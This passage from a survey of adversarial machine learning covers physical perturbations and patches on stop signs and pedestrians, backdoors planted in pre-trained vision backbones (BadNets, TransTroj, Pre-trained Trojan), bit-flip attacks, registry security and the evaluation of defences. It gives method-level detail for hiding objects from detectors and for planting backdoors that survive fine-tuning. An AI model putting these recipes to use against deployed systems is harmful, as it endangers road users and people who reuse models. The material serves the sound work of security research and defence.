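The perturbations transferred well only between similar networks. Those made for FR-ZF-07 lowered mAP from 61.1% to 22.2% on the same architecture trained on more images, but only from 69.1% to 66.0% on FR-VGG-07. A perturbation made for the segmenter FCN-VGG also transferred to detection, cutting FR-VGG-07's mAP from 68.9% to 56.3% on another set of images, while one made for FCN-Alex left it at 68.6%. Xie and colleagues attribute the transfer to the shared VGG architecture. However, developers normally start both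 detectors and segmenters from ImageNet weights, so the two VGG networks may also have had similar weights, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

An attacker may prefer a less obvious failure. Akhtar and Mian describe a universal perturbation by Metzen and colleagues that can remove pedestrians from a segmented road scene while leaving most of the scene unchanged. The mIoU would hardly change. In a dataset with 20 classes, losing one class completely lowers it by at most five points.

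### Printing and photographing an attack

A printed perturbation has to survive several changes before it reaches the network. The printer can't reproduce every colour, the camera adds blur and noise, and the lighting shifts the brightness. The viewing angle also distorts the pattern, and distance shrinks it. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next averages to zero once the object appears half as large.

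Kurakin and colleagues tested the simplest case. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages under indoor light with a phone held roughly straight on. They cropped the photos automatically, using QR codes in the corners of the pages, and gave the crops to a pre-trained Inception v3. The table shows accuracy at a perturbation limit of 16/255 for 102 randomly chosen images per attack.

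| Attack | Clean photos | Adversarial photos | Adversarial files, not printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| BIM, away from the correct class | 72.9% | 49.0% | 28.4% |
| BIM, towards the least likely class | 71.1% | 60.0% | 1.0% |

The least-likely-class attack reduced accuracy the most on the digital files but the least on photographs of the printed images. The researchers also report a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly once they have been photographed. It was 12.5% for FGSM and 72.2% for the least-likely-class attack, probably because the latter is iterated and depends on finer detail. The samples are small, and accuracy on clean files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across the paper's experiments, so differences of a few points mean little.

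An attacker can also choose which images to print. When the researchers kept only images that the model had confidently misclassified in digital form, the model classified just 5.1% of the photographed FGSM images correctly.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations of 2/255 to 16/255 failed after printing. Attacks that instead computed the loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed image often reduced accuracy to zero. The test used only six images, so it shows that such attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would work.

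### Averaging over viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted objects that would fool a classifier from many angles. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), solves

maximise E[log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂],

where y_t is the attacker's chosen label, t is a randomly chosen transformation, and E is the average over transformations. LAB is a colour system in which distances roughly match the differences that people see, and λ sets how strongly the attacker penalises visible changes.

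Suppose one perturbation gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.60 from both. Ignoring the colour term, their average log-probabilities are −2.31 and −0.51. The second perturbation scores higher under EOT's objective because the logarithm heavily penalises a view from which the attack fails.

At each step, the attacker samples transformations and averages the gradients computed under them. For a flat image, the transformations include rotation, scaling, brightness and noise. For a solid object, x is the surface colouring and t renders the object from a random position. For a given view, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those colours.

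| Test on the public Inception v3 | Correct without attack | Given the attacker's label | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, simulated views | 70.0% | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 coloured 3D models, simulated views | 68.8% | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle", 100 photos | 100% | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso", 100 photos | 100% | 59% | 10% |

The simulation for the printed objects also varied the lighting, camera noise and printing errors. Only two objects were printed, so the difference between the results for the turtle and the baseball isn't enough to tell which kinds of object are easiest to attack. Athalye and colleagues note that covering a wider range of views generally requires changing the object more.

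### Patches on signs and people

An adversarial patch covers only one part of a scene, but the attacker can give it any colours. It is usually visible, and the attacker can print it and stick it on an object.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tried to make stop signs disappear from the output of YOLO v2. This detector divides an image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. A single surviving box can reveal the sign, so the attacker lowers the highest stop-sign probability among all of them:

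minimise E[max P(s, b)] + penalties,

where s is a cell, b is a box, and E averages over scenes with different positions, sizes and perspectives. If three boxes give probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack works on the 0.6 until another box becomes the highest. The penalties favour smooth patterns and printable colours, and a mask keeps the changes on the sign.

The researchers filmed a sign covered by a full-size poster and a real sign with two rectangular stickers on it, at distances of up to 30 feet. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

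| Detector and attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster made for YOLO v2 | 85.9% | 40.2% |

YOLO v2's 80 classes match those of COCO, a large public set of labelled photographs, which suggests that Eykholt and colleagues used the detector's public weights. They left tests with moving vehicles for later work. They also made stickers that caused the detector to report stop signs that weren't there, but described those results as preliminary.

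*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which researchers attached a patch printed on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector missed the pedestrian with the patch but found them with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank, so covering part of the chest wasn't enough to hide them. The low speed made careful filming easier, though, because a camera recording 30 frames per second takes about 15 frames per metre at 7 km/h and about two at 50 km/h.

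### The dispute over practical importance

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports the main experiment behind the scepticism that Akhtar and Mian answered in their 2018 survey. Lu and colleagues downloaded a YOLO detector pre-trained on COCO, attacked 100 cropped photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them again. The table shows how often YOLO detected the sign.

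| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| BIM | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

They also fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. The detector rarely made a mistake that they could attribute to the attack. In one run it classified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over recent frames.

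The results at 1.5 metres are weaker evidence than they look, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left few detections for the attacks to prevent. At half a metre, BIM cut detection by more than half. One test, of just 30 images, also goes against the claim that distance protects the detector. Its FGSM signs were computed on a separate road-sign classifier and had coarser patterns, and at 1.5 metres YOLO detected only 7% of them, compared with 30% of the unaltered signs.

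Lu and colleagues were more cautious in their text than in their title. They wrote that adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make them work under most viewing conditions. The survey omits that condition, but it does note that their attacks were "somewhat primitive", which is fair because none of the three averaged over viewpoints.

Evtimov and colleagues then made stop signs that fooled road-sign classifiers from many positions. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran public pre-trained versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same videos and found that both detectors still recognised the signs. They argued that the original test had been too easy because it cropped each image closely around the sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels, which removed most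 of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern keeps shifting within them.

That was a sound objection to treating a classifier as a stand-in for a detector. But the signs had been designed to fool the classifiers, so the experiment tested whether an attack would transfer to a detector, not whether someone could attack one directly.

Successful attacks followed within months, some of them from the sceptics themselves. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry) reported examples that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, including physical objects, although the changes had to be large. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes stop signs that fooled an off-the-shelf Faster R-CNN. The paper describes the changes as overt, and a person would be expected to notice them but still recognise the sign.

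The figures from Eykholt and colleagues also weaken the majority-vote argument. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the poster in 72.5% of frames, so a vote over all of them would have missed it too. Faster R-CNN missed it in 40.2%, so a vote would have detected it. Driving systems can also track objects from frame to frame, and *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones.

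*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes a different sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on how well the attacks work. Anyone who wants to hide a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway. This is persuasive for stop signs, but less so when the attack is a sticker that people ignore, since nobody will hurry to repair a sign they can still read. It also doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses.

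### Commercial and complete driving systems

Most of these experiments used public models without further training, whereas a commercial car runs its own model alongside other software and keeps a record of what it has already detected.

Some early attacks on commercial cars succeeded. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an experiment in which road markings made Tesla's Autopilot follow a false lane towards oncoming traffic. Later results are more mixed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports what its researchers call the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks worked every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

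The researchers think one important reason is spatial memorisation, in which the system stores the locations of signs it has detected. If one confident detection is enough for the car to store a sign's location, an attacker has to hide the sign during the whole approach. A patch that works in 90% of frames would hide the sign in all of 20 frames only 12% of the time if the frames were independent. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the true figure could be higher, but a miss rate of 72.5% would not be enough if the system confidently detected the sign in the other frames. Spatial memorisation could also help an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because the car might store the sign's location after a brief detection.

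*Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on research systems that turn camera images into driving plans. The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from driving logs, not a real road. In one log, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way. Across the logs, patches lowered the driving score of a planner called GTRS-Dense by at most 3.3%, while attacks on the digital images did substantial damage. The paper attributes the patches' small effect to the difficulty of making one patch work in every scene and warns against treating it as evidence of general robustness.

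A small perception error can also grow, because a wrong turn changes what the camera sees next. *AD²* (2026), which tests complete driving agents with this feedback, notes that most earlier work examined individual components and that researchers have done very little testing of the whole loop under attack. Developers therefore can't infer how often an attack would cause a crash from a detector's mAP or the share of frames it misses.

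## Pre-trained models tampered with before they are reused

An attacker who can change a model's weights before other people download them does not need to find weaknesses in an untampered network. Users then adapt and deploy a model that is already damaged. Surveys of adversarial attacks mostly leave out this subject, so the evidence comes from individual papers.

In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), such an attacker wants the model the user builds to be accurate on the user's own test images, because the user would otherwise reject it. The attacker also wants the model to give a different answer from an honestly trained one whenever an image contains the attacker's trigger pattern. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this backdoor, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

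A backdoor trigger gives the attacker more freedom than an adversarial patch, because the attacker can choose almost any pattern and train the network to respond to it. A patch has to exploit weaknesses the network already has.

### BadNets and the Swedish road signs

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors through the training data. They added a trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies wrong labels and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In a test on handwritten digits, the trigger was a few bright pixels in a corner, meant to make the network read each digit as the next one up. The network did so on more than 99% of triggered images. Its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

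They then trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. When stop signs carried a trigger about the size of a sticky note, the detector labelled 90–94% of them as speed limits, depending on the picture on the note. The researchers also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

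The test of reuse started with a version of the network whose trigger caused random wrong answers. An imagined user downloaded it and adapted it to sort Swedish signs into five classes. The user kept the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained the three layers after them from scratch on clean images only.

The backdoor became much weaker. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a clean network shown the same images. To strengthen the backdoor, the researchers looked for neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They found three groups and multiplied the weights leading into them by a factor k before publishing the model. If such a neuron outputs 2 on a triggered image, k = 20 raises the output to about 40, which gives it a much stronger effect on the later layers.

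| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Gu and colleagues single out k = 20, which they describe as lowering accuracy by 25% on triggered images and 3% on clean ones. Their results support the first figure (70.2 − 45.1 = 25.1 points) but not the second, since clean accuracy is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below that of the backdoored network at k = 1. An attacker worried about being noticed might prefer k = 10, which lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points on clean signs but still lowers it by 20.5 on triggered ones.

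The user in the experiment never retrained the layers that detect the trigger, so the result is weaker evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning than is often assumed. The new layers were trained on clean signs, which barely activate the trigger neurons, so the training did little to make the layers ignore those neurons. The experiment also doesn't show whether an attacker could choose which wrong answer the adapted network gives, because the researchers designed this version of the backdoor only to cause mistakes.

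### One chosen image

*Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that needs no trigger pattern. The attacker wants one particular image, such as a photograph of one patient's skin, to receive a chosen wrong label. They have that image, one reference image from the desired class, and an untampered public backbone, but they know nothing about the user's classifier or training data.

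The attack changes a small number of the backbone's weights:

1. Make slightly noisy copies of both images, leaving the parts that matter most for classification intact.
2. Find the features that stay large and stable across the copies. Feature i gets the score sᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ, where μᵢ is its average and σᵢ its standard deviation. A feature that averages 4 with a deviation of 0.5 scores 8, while one that averages 4 with a deviation of 4 scores only 1.
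3. For each weight in a chosen layer, estimate from the gradients how far changing it would move the target image's features towards the reference image's, and how much it would disturb the reference image's own features.
4. Change only the weights with a large first effect and a small second one, then repeat until the target image's features stop moving.

The attacker would like to leave everyone else's images alone but doesn't have them. The disturbance to the reference image serves as a substitute.

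Ji and colleagues tested this attack on an Inception v3 backbone, which they adapted to sort skin lesions into three classes. In the main test, 98% of the chosen images received the attacker's label. Accuracy on the lesion dataset fell by only 0.3 percentage points from 77.2%, which could easily be due to randomness in training. When the attack targeted ten images at once, all ten were misdiagnosed in 90% of attempts, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

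The user in these tests fine-tuned the whole system, and the attack still succeeded about 96% of the time after 400 passes through the data. A test on a speech recogniser, in which changes to the middle layers lasted best, suggests why. Changes to layers near the input had to be large, which damaged accuracy, and fine-tuning tended to overwrite changes to layers near the output. The attack probably also survives because the chosen image isn't in the user's training set, so fine-tuning doesn't directly correct the mistake.

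The attack's success rate fell to 80% when the user's classifier included an extra convolutional layer on top of the backbone. A single tampered backbone was enough to disrupt a steering system that combined three camera views. The squared error in the steering angle was 0.22 on the chosen scenes, compared with an average of 0.018 for the untampered system.

This attack suits an attacker who knows in advance which image the system will see, while a backdoor with a general trigger is more useful to one who wants to choose the image later.

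### From classifiers to detectors

Many people download an ImageNet classifier to build an object detector with it. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that older backdoors rarely work after this change of task. A BadNets backdoor worked on 99.99% of triggered images in the original classifier but on 0.03% in a detector built from it.

A backdoor planted in a pre-trained classifier may fail when the model is reused for object detection, for two reasons. A detector relies on different high-level features than a classifier does, so the later layers may ignore the trigger. The usual backdoor training also teaches the network to associate the target class with the whole image, trigger and background together, whereas a detector has to label the small region that contains the trigger.

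Their attack, Pre-trained Trojan, deals with each problem separately. For the first, a generator paints the texture of the target class onto an unrelated picture, for example banana texture on a cartoon character. It minimises

L = L_content + α·L_style,

where L_content keeps the picture's shapes and L_style makes its colours and textures resemble those in 40 photographs of bananas. Texture is a low-level feature that classifiers and detectors both use. The balance is delicate: success in the detector was 88% at α = 10⁵ but 35% at a tenth of that value and 24% at ten times it.

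For the second problem, the attacker places the trigger alone on a white background and labels the image "banana". The researchers added 1,300 such images to ImageNet, or 0.1% of the training set. Putting the same trigger on ordinary photographs instead reduced the attack's success rate from 88.2% to 20.4%.

The attack counts as successful if the detector draws a box around the trigger and labels it as the target class. On COCO, a detector using a backbone with a banana backdoor did this for 99.0% of triggers, and backdoors for umbrellas, oranges and zebras reached 87–94%. Results were similar for a segmentation model. Performance on images without triggers barely changed, with a mean average precision of 49.8% with the banana backdoor and 49.4% with no backdoor.

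In all these tests the user froze the backbone and trained only the parts added to it. When Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the backbone's later stages, the attack's success rate on ImageNet detection fell from 88.2% to below 20% after six passes through the data. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning can remove the backdoor. The attack was also weaker on two large vision transformers, where it succeeded 53–56% of the time, and on detectors that estimate objects' positions in three dimensions, where it succeeded 10–12% of the time.

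The paper reports that an *untampered* transformer gave the target label to 100% of triggered images in classification, but doesn't explain why. The figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, the banana texture alone fooled the classifier, and the backdoor made a difference only in detection, where the untampered model's rate was 0.7%.

### A trigger that the user's own data reinforces

Fine-tuning tends to erase a backdoor because the trigger never appears in the user's images, so the network gradually loses the association between the trigger and the target class. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Hao Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with a trigger whose features in the backbone already resemble those of the target class. If the target is "dog", every photograph of a dog in the user's dataset then helps preserve the backdoor.

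Their attack, TransTroj, needs about ten pictures of the target class from the internet and a large set of unlabelled images. Let F be the honest backbone and r the average of its features for the ten pictures. The attacker first looks for one perturbation t that solves

maximise the average of cos(F(x + t), r) subject to ‖t‖∞ ≤ 10/255.

This is a universal perturbation of the kind that attackers compute for untampered backbones. The second stage is the tampering. The attacker trains a new backbone F̃ to

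maximise the average of cos(F̃(x + t), r) + 10·cos(F̃(x), F(x)).

The first term moves the features of triggered images still closer to those of the target class. The second keeps the features of clean images where they were, so that the model remains useful. (The published loss for this stage lacks the minus signs that it needs, and minimising it as printed would push the features apart.)

The researchers fine-tuned all the weights on six tasks, including small photographs, traffic signs and pets, for 20 passes through the data. The table shows the average success of TransTroj and two earlier backdoors across the six tasks, calculated from the paper's results. Like TransTroj, BadEncoder ties its trigger to pictures of a target class, but it uses a fixed patch. NeuBA ties its trigger to output values chosen in advance.

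| Backbone | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.0% | 7.2% | 99.5% |
| VGG-11 | 31.1% | 55.5% | 96.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.2% | 69.0% | 99.9% |

TransTroj's lowest result on any task was 91.5%. Clean accuracy stayed within a point of the untampered model's in most cases, but on pet photographs it fell by about 3.5 points for both VGG-11 and ViT-B/16. A user who had also fine-tuned an untampered copy might notice that gap, but few users would have a reason to make the comparison.

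The attacker can plant several backdoors in the same model. With five triggers for five target classes, attack success ranged from 98.2% to almost 100%. The researchers also tried to remove the backdoor by replacing the later layers with random weights. On the pets task, attack success stayed high until they had replaced the last four convolutional layers of ResNet-18. It then fell from 99.7% to 32.9%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 88.3% to 79.5%.

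Part of this success could come from the perturbation alone, but the universal perturbation that Lei and colleagues tried on untampered backbones was much less reliable. Their backbones and data were different, but the gap suggests that the second stage contributes a good deal.

Hao Wang and colleagues call the attack task-agnostic, but it works as intended only if the user's task includes the target class. A "sunflower" backdoor succeeded on three datasets that all contain sunflowers. In a model that grades steel plates, the trigger would presumably still push every image towards the same label, but the attacker couldn't know in advance which.

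The four papers report different results on whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Fine-tuning part of the backbone nearly removed Pre-trained Trojan, while TransTroj still worked after every weight was retrained. Full fine-tuning gives users some protection against careless or older backdoors, but little against those whose designers expected it.

### Damage to every answer

An attacker may simply want the model to fail. Indiscriminate attacks lower accuracy on all inputs, which makes them much easier to notice. A user who tests the downloaded model on a few hundred labelled images will see the damage and choose another model. These attacks are therefore more plausible where the attacker can damage the model after that test, or can blame the damage on a poor dataset.

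*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Yiwei Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies the second possibility. Despite the title, the attacker does not tamper with the backbone, but adds poisoned images to the data on which the user trains a linear head. One version optimises the images directly. Another first chooses bad weights for the head, then finds features that would lead training towards those weights, then looks for images that produce those features. Users who adapted the backbone to a new dataset were more vulnerable than those who stayed with the original dataset.

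Other attackers change the stored weights. Networks often use 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Flipping the sign bit turns a weight of 0.01 into −0.01, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹⁶ (65,536), giving about 655. A single weight that large can dominate its layer's output.

In *No Data, No Optimization* (2025), Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv show that flipping a few sign bits can ruin a model. Their method selects large weights in the early layers, where an error affects every later layer, and it needs no images to do so. Flipping two sign bits in a ResNet-50 cut its ImageNet accuracy by 99.8%. This must be a relative drop, so a model that started at 76% would keep about 0.15%. The attacker must be able to change the weights, either in the file or in memory.

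*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrates a way to flip bits in a graphics processor's memory. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. The attack produced eight flips on an Nvidia A6000 with error correction turned off. A single flip in the exponent of one weight reduced an ImageNet model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

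That attacker has to run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, as a customer of a shared cloud service might. Flipping bits in memory leaves the published model intact, so loading it again restores the lost accuracy. The attack threatens whoever runs the model, while a backdoor in the published weights can reach everyone who downloads them.

### How engineers choose a model

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model still has to persuade people to use it. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who build and reuse models on Hugging Face. Six worked with vision models and 11 with language models.

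The engineers described much the same process. They first decide whether a pre-trained model suits the task, then search the registry for candidates, fine-tune and compare a few, and deploy the best. Nearly all used popularity as a guide, and one said many downloads made a model a good place to start. They also favoured models from large technology companies, whose datasets they expected to be clean.

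These habits protect users from unknown uploaders, but they also give attackers more reason to tamper with a popular model or imitate one convincingly. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that popular models have more descendants, and that popularity correlates strongly with the quality of a model's documentation. Neither correlation shows that documentation attracts users, but an attacker can easily write a good description. The study also found that models gain and lose popularity faster than packages in ordinary software registries, which may give new models a better chance of being adopted.

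Nine of the 12 engineers said that a model's real accuracy or speed often differed from what its publisher claimed. Two had followed the published steps on the same hardware and still couldn't reproduce the results. Ten complained of missing information, such as training data or licences, and only three raised security or privacy concerns. Unreliable claims help an attacker, because someone who is used to models falling short of their published accuracy is unlikely to suspect a backdoor when a model scores four points lower than claimed.

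### What registries check

In 2017 the main source of pre-trained vision models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page with links to 39 models. An attacker could edit the page to point a link to another file. A hash, a short code computed from a file, lets a user check that a download matches what the publisher listed, but Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without one. Another model's hash didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments under the entry mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's owner had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash.

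Hugging Face offered better protection by August 2022, when Jiang and colleagues copied the histories of 63,182 model packages. Few publishers used it:

| Protection | What it does | Use in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified organisations | Confirms that an organisation controls its web domain | 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) |
| Signed commits | Shows who made a change to a model | 132 of 63,182 packages (0.21%) |
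| Malware scan | Looks for known malicious files | Ran automatically and flagged no packages |

Any member with write permission could change all of an organisation's models, so an attacker with one stolen account could tamper with them all. The study shows that many models depend on a few popular ones, but it gives conflicting counts of those built on the most popular architecture, 10,247 in one place and 1,673 in another.

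In *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the security company Protect AI and Hugging Face report scanning 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and finding about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These scans mainly look for files that run hidden code when loaded. Some formats for storing weights allow this, which can let an attacker take over the user's computer regardless of what the network predicts. Scanners can miss malicious files. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that had escaped detection because their files were packed in an unusual way.

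Signing models has also become easier. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for it in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year. A signature shows that a file comes from its stated publisher and hasn't changed since it was signed. Checking it would reveal that someone had swapped the weights on a server, but not that a dishonest publisher had added a backdoor before signing.

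A malware scan doesn't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. Ji and colleagues point out that signatures have a limit too. Converting a model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes nearly every weight slightly, so the original's signature no longer matches the copy. Their attack needed only similarly small changes, as little as 0.0001 per weight, so a user who compares the two files can't easily tell rounding from tampering.

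## Defences for people who reuse a model, and how they are tested

People who build on a public backbone can train it to resist attacks, filter images before the model processes them, or start from a backbone that someone else has hardened. Researchers have published hundreds of such defences, but many failed when other researchers attacked them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. A defence's published accuracy under attack therefore means little unless the reader knows how strong the attack was.

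### How a defence can hide gradients

Most white-box attacks use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail, although images that fool the model still exist within the budget. Defensive distillation worked this way, as Carlini and Wagner showed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same problem in many later defences. They describe three ways in which it arises:

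- The defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. A value of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and it still becomes 0.4 if the attacker raises it to 0.44, so the computed gradient is zero.
- The defence makes random changes, such as resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random size may point the wrong way for the next.
- The defence runs the image through a network many times, for example to pull it back towards natural images. A gradient traced through such a long calculation can become enormous or shrink to almost nothing.

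Attackers can work around all of these. Against rounding, they apply the step normally when computing the model's answer but ignore it when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, they use

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

In the example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.4. If the gradient shows that a higher value would help the attack, they keep raising the pixel from 0.43. Once the pixel passes 0.45, the rounding step returns 0.5 and the classifier receives a different image. The attacker can handle a defence that makes random changes by averaging the gradient over many random draws, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. If the defence runs a long loop, they search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, so they don't need to trace the gradient through it.

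Athalye and colleagues tried this on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. Four fell to 0% accuracy and two others to 5% and 9%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the seven papers proposed adding. One of the two defences that didn't hide gradients, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of about 8/255.

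Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still doesn't succeed every time.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

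Two of these signs, the ones about larger and unlimited budgets, appear in Fox and colleagues' tests of LLaVA and Llama. Neither model had a defence, so the signs can also indicate a badly run attack.

Researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as a sufficient test of a defence, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it isn't. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and conclude that the five signs don't cover every case of hidden gradients.

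### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. For instance, if the defender adds a second network that rejects suspicious images, an adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that fools both that network and the classifier. Such attacks are the fairest test, but they take time and skill. RobustBench calls them "great" but says that nobody can standardise them.

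AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, is the usual substitute:

- a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that sets its own step size and raises the ordinary classification loss
- another version that uses differences between logits, divided by the logits' spread
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, much as DeepFool does
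- Square Attack, which changes random square blocks and needs only the model's scores

The attacks have different weaknesses. Multiplying all the logits by 100, roughly what defensive distillation did, can flatten the ordinary loss but leaves the loss based on logit differences unchanged. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can still succeed against a defence that makes them useless. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail, so the combined accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under any one of them.

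A network's measured robustness can vary widely with the attack used to test it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. A network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) scored between 48.10% and 60.44%, depending on the attack.

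AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence, so RobustBench restricts which models people can enter. A model must have generally non-zero gradients, give the same answer each time, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules correspond closely to the three ways of hiding gradients. They make the leaderboard more trustworthy, but a user whose defence breaks one of them can't rely on an AutoAttack score alone.

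Even with these rules, some published defences gave little or no protection. In a late-2020 edition of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, four models with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% scored 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% for an ordinary, undefended network.

### The current leaderboard

*VanillaBench* gives the most robust models on the leaderboard as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

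| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in ℓ2 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in ℓ∞ | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training. When a feature's value is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces the value with the average. If the average is 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0 but 3.0 stays as it is. An attacker then has to move features further before later layers receive any change.

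The best CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 was 65.87% in late 2020 and has risen by about nine points since. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted to it, but a user can't assume so.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training is the basis of most of these models. *Nasty Adversarial Training*, a 2026 conference paper, names it and robust distillation, in which one network learns from a robust one, as the most effective defences without a formal guarantee. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

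minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum covers all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

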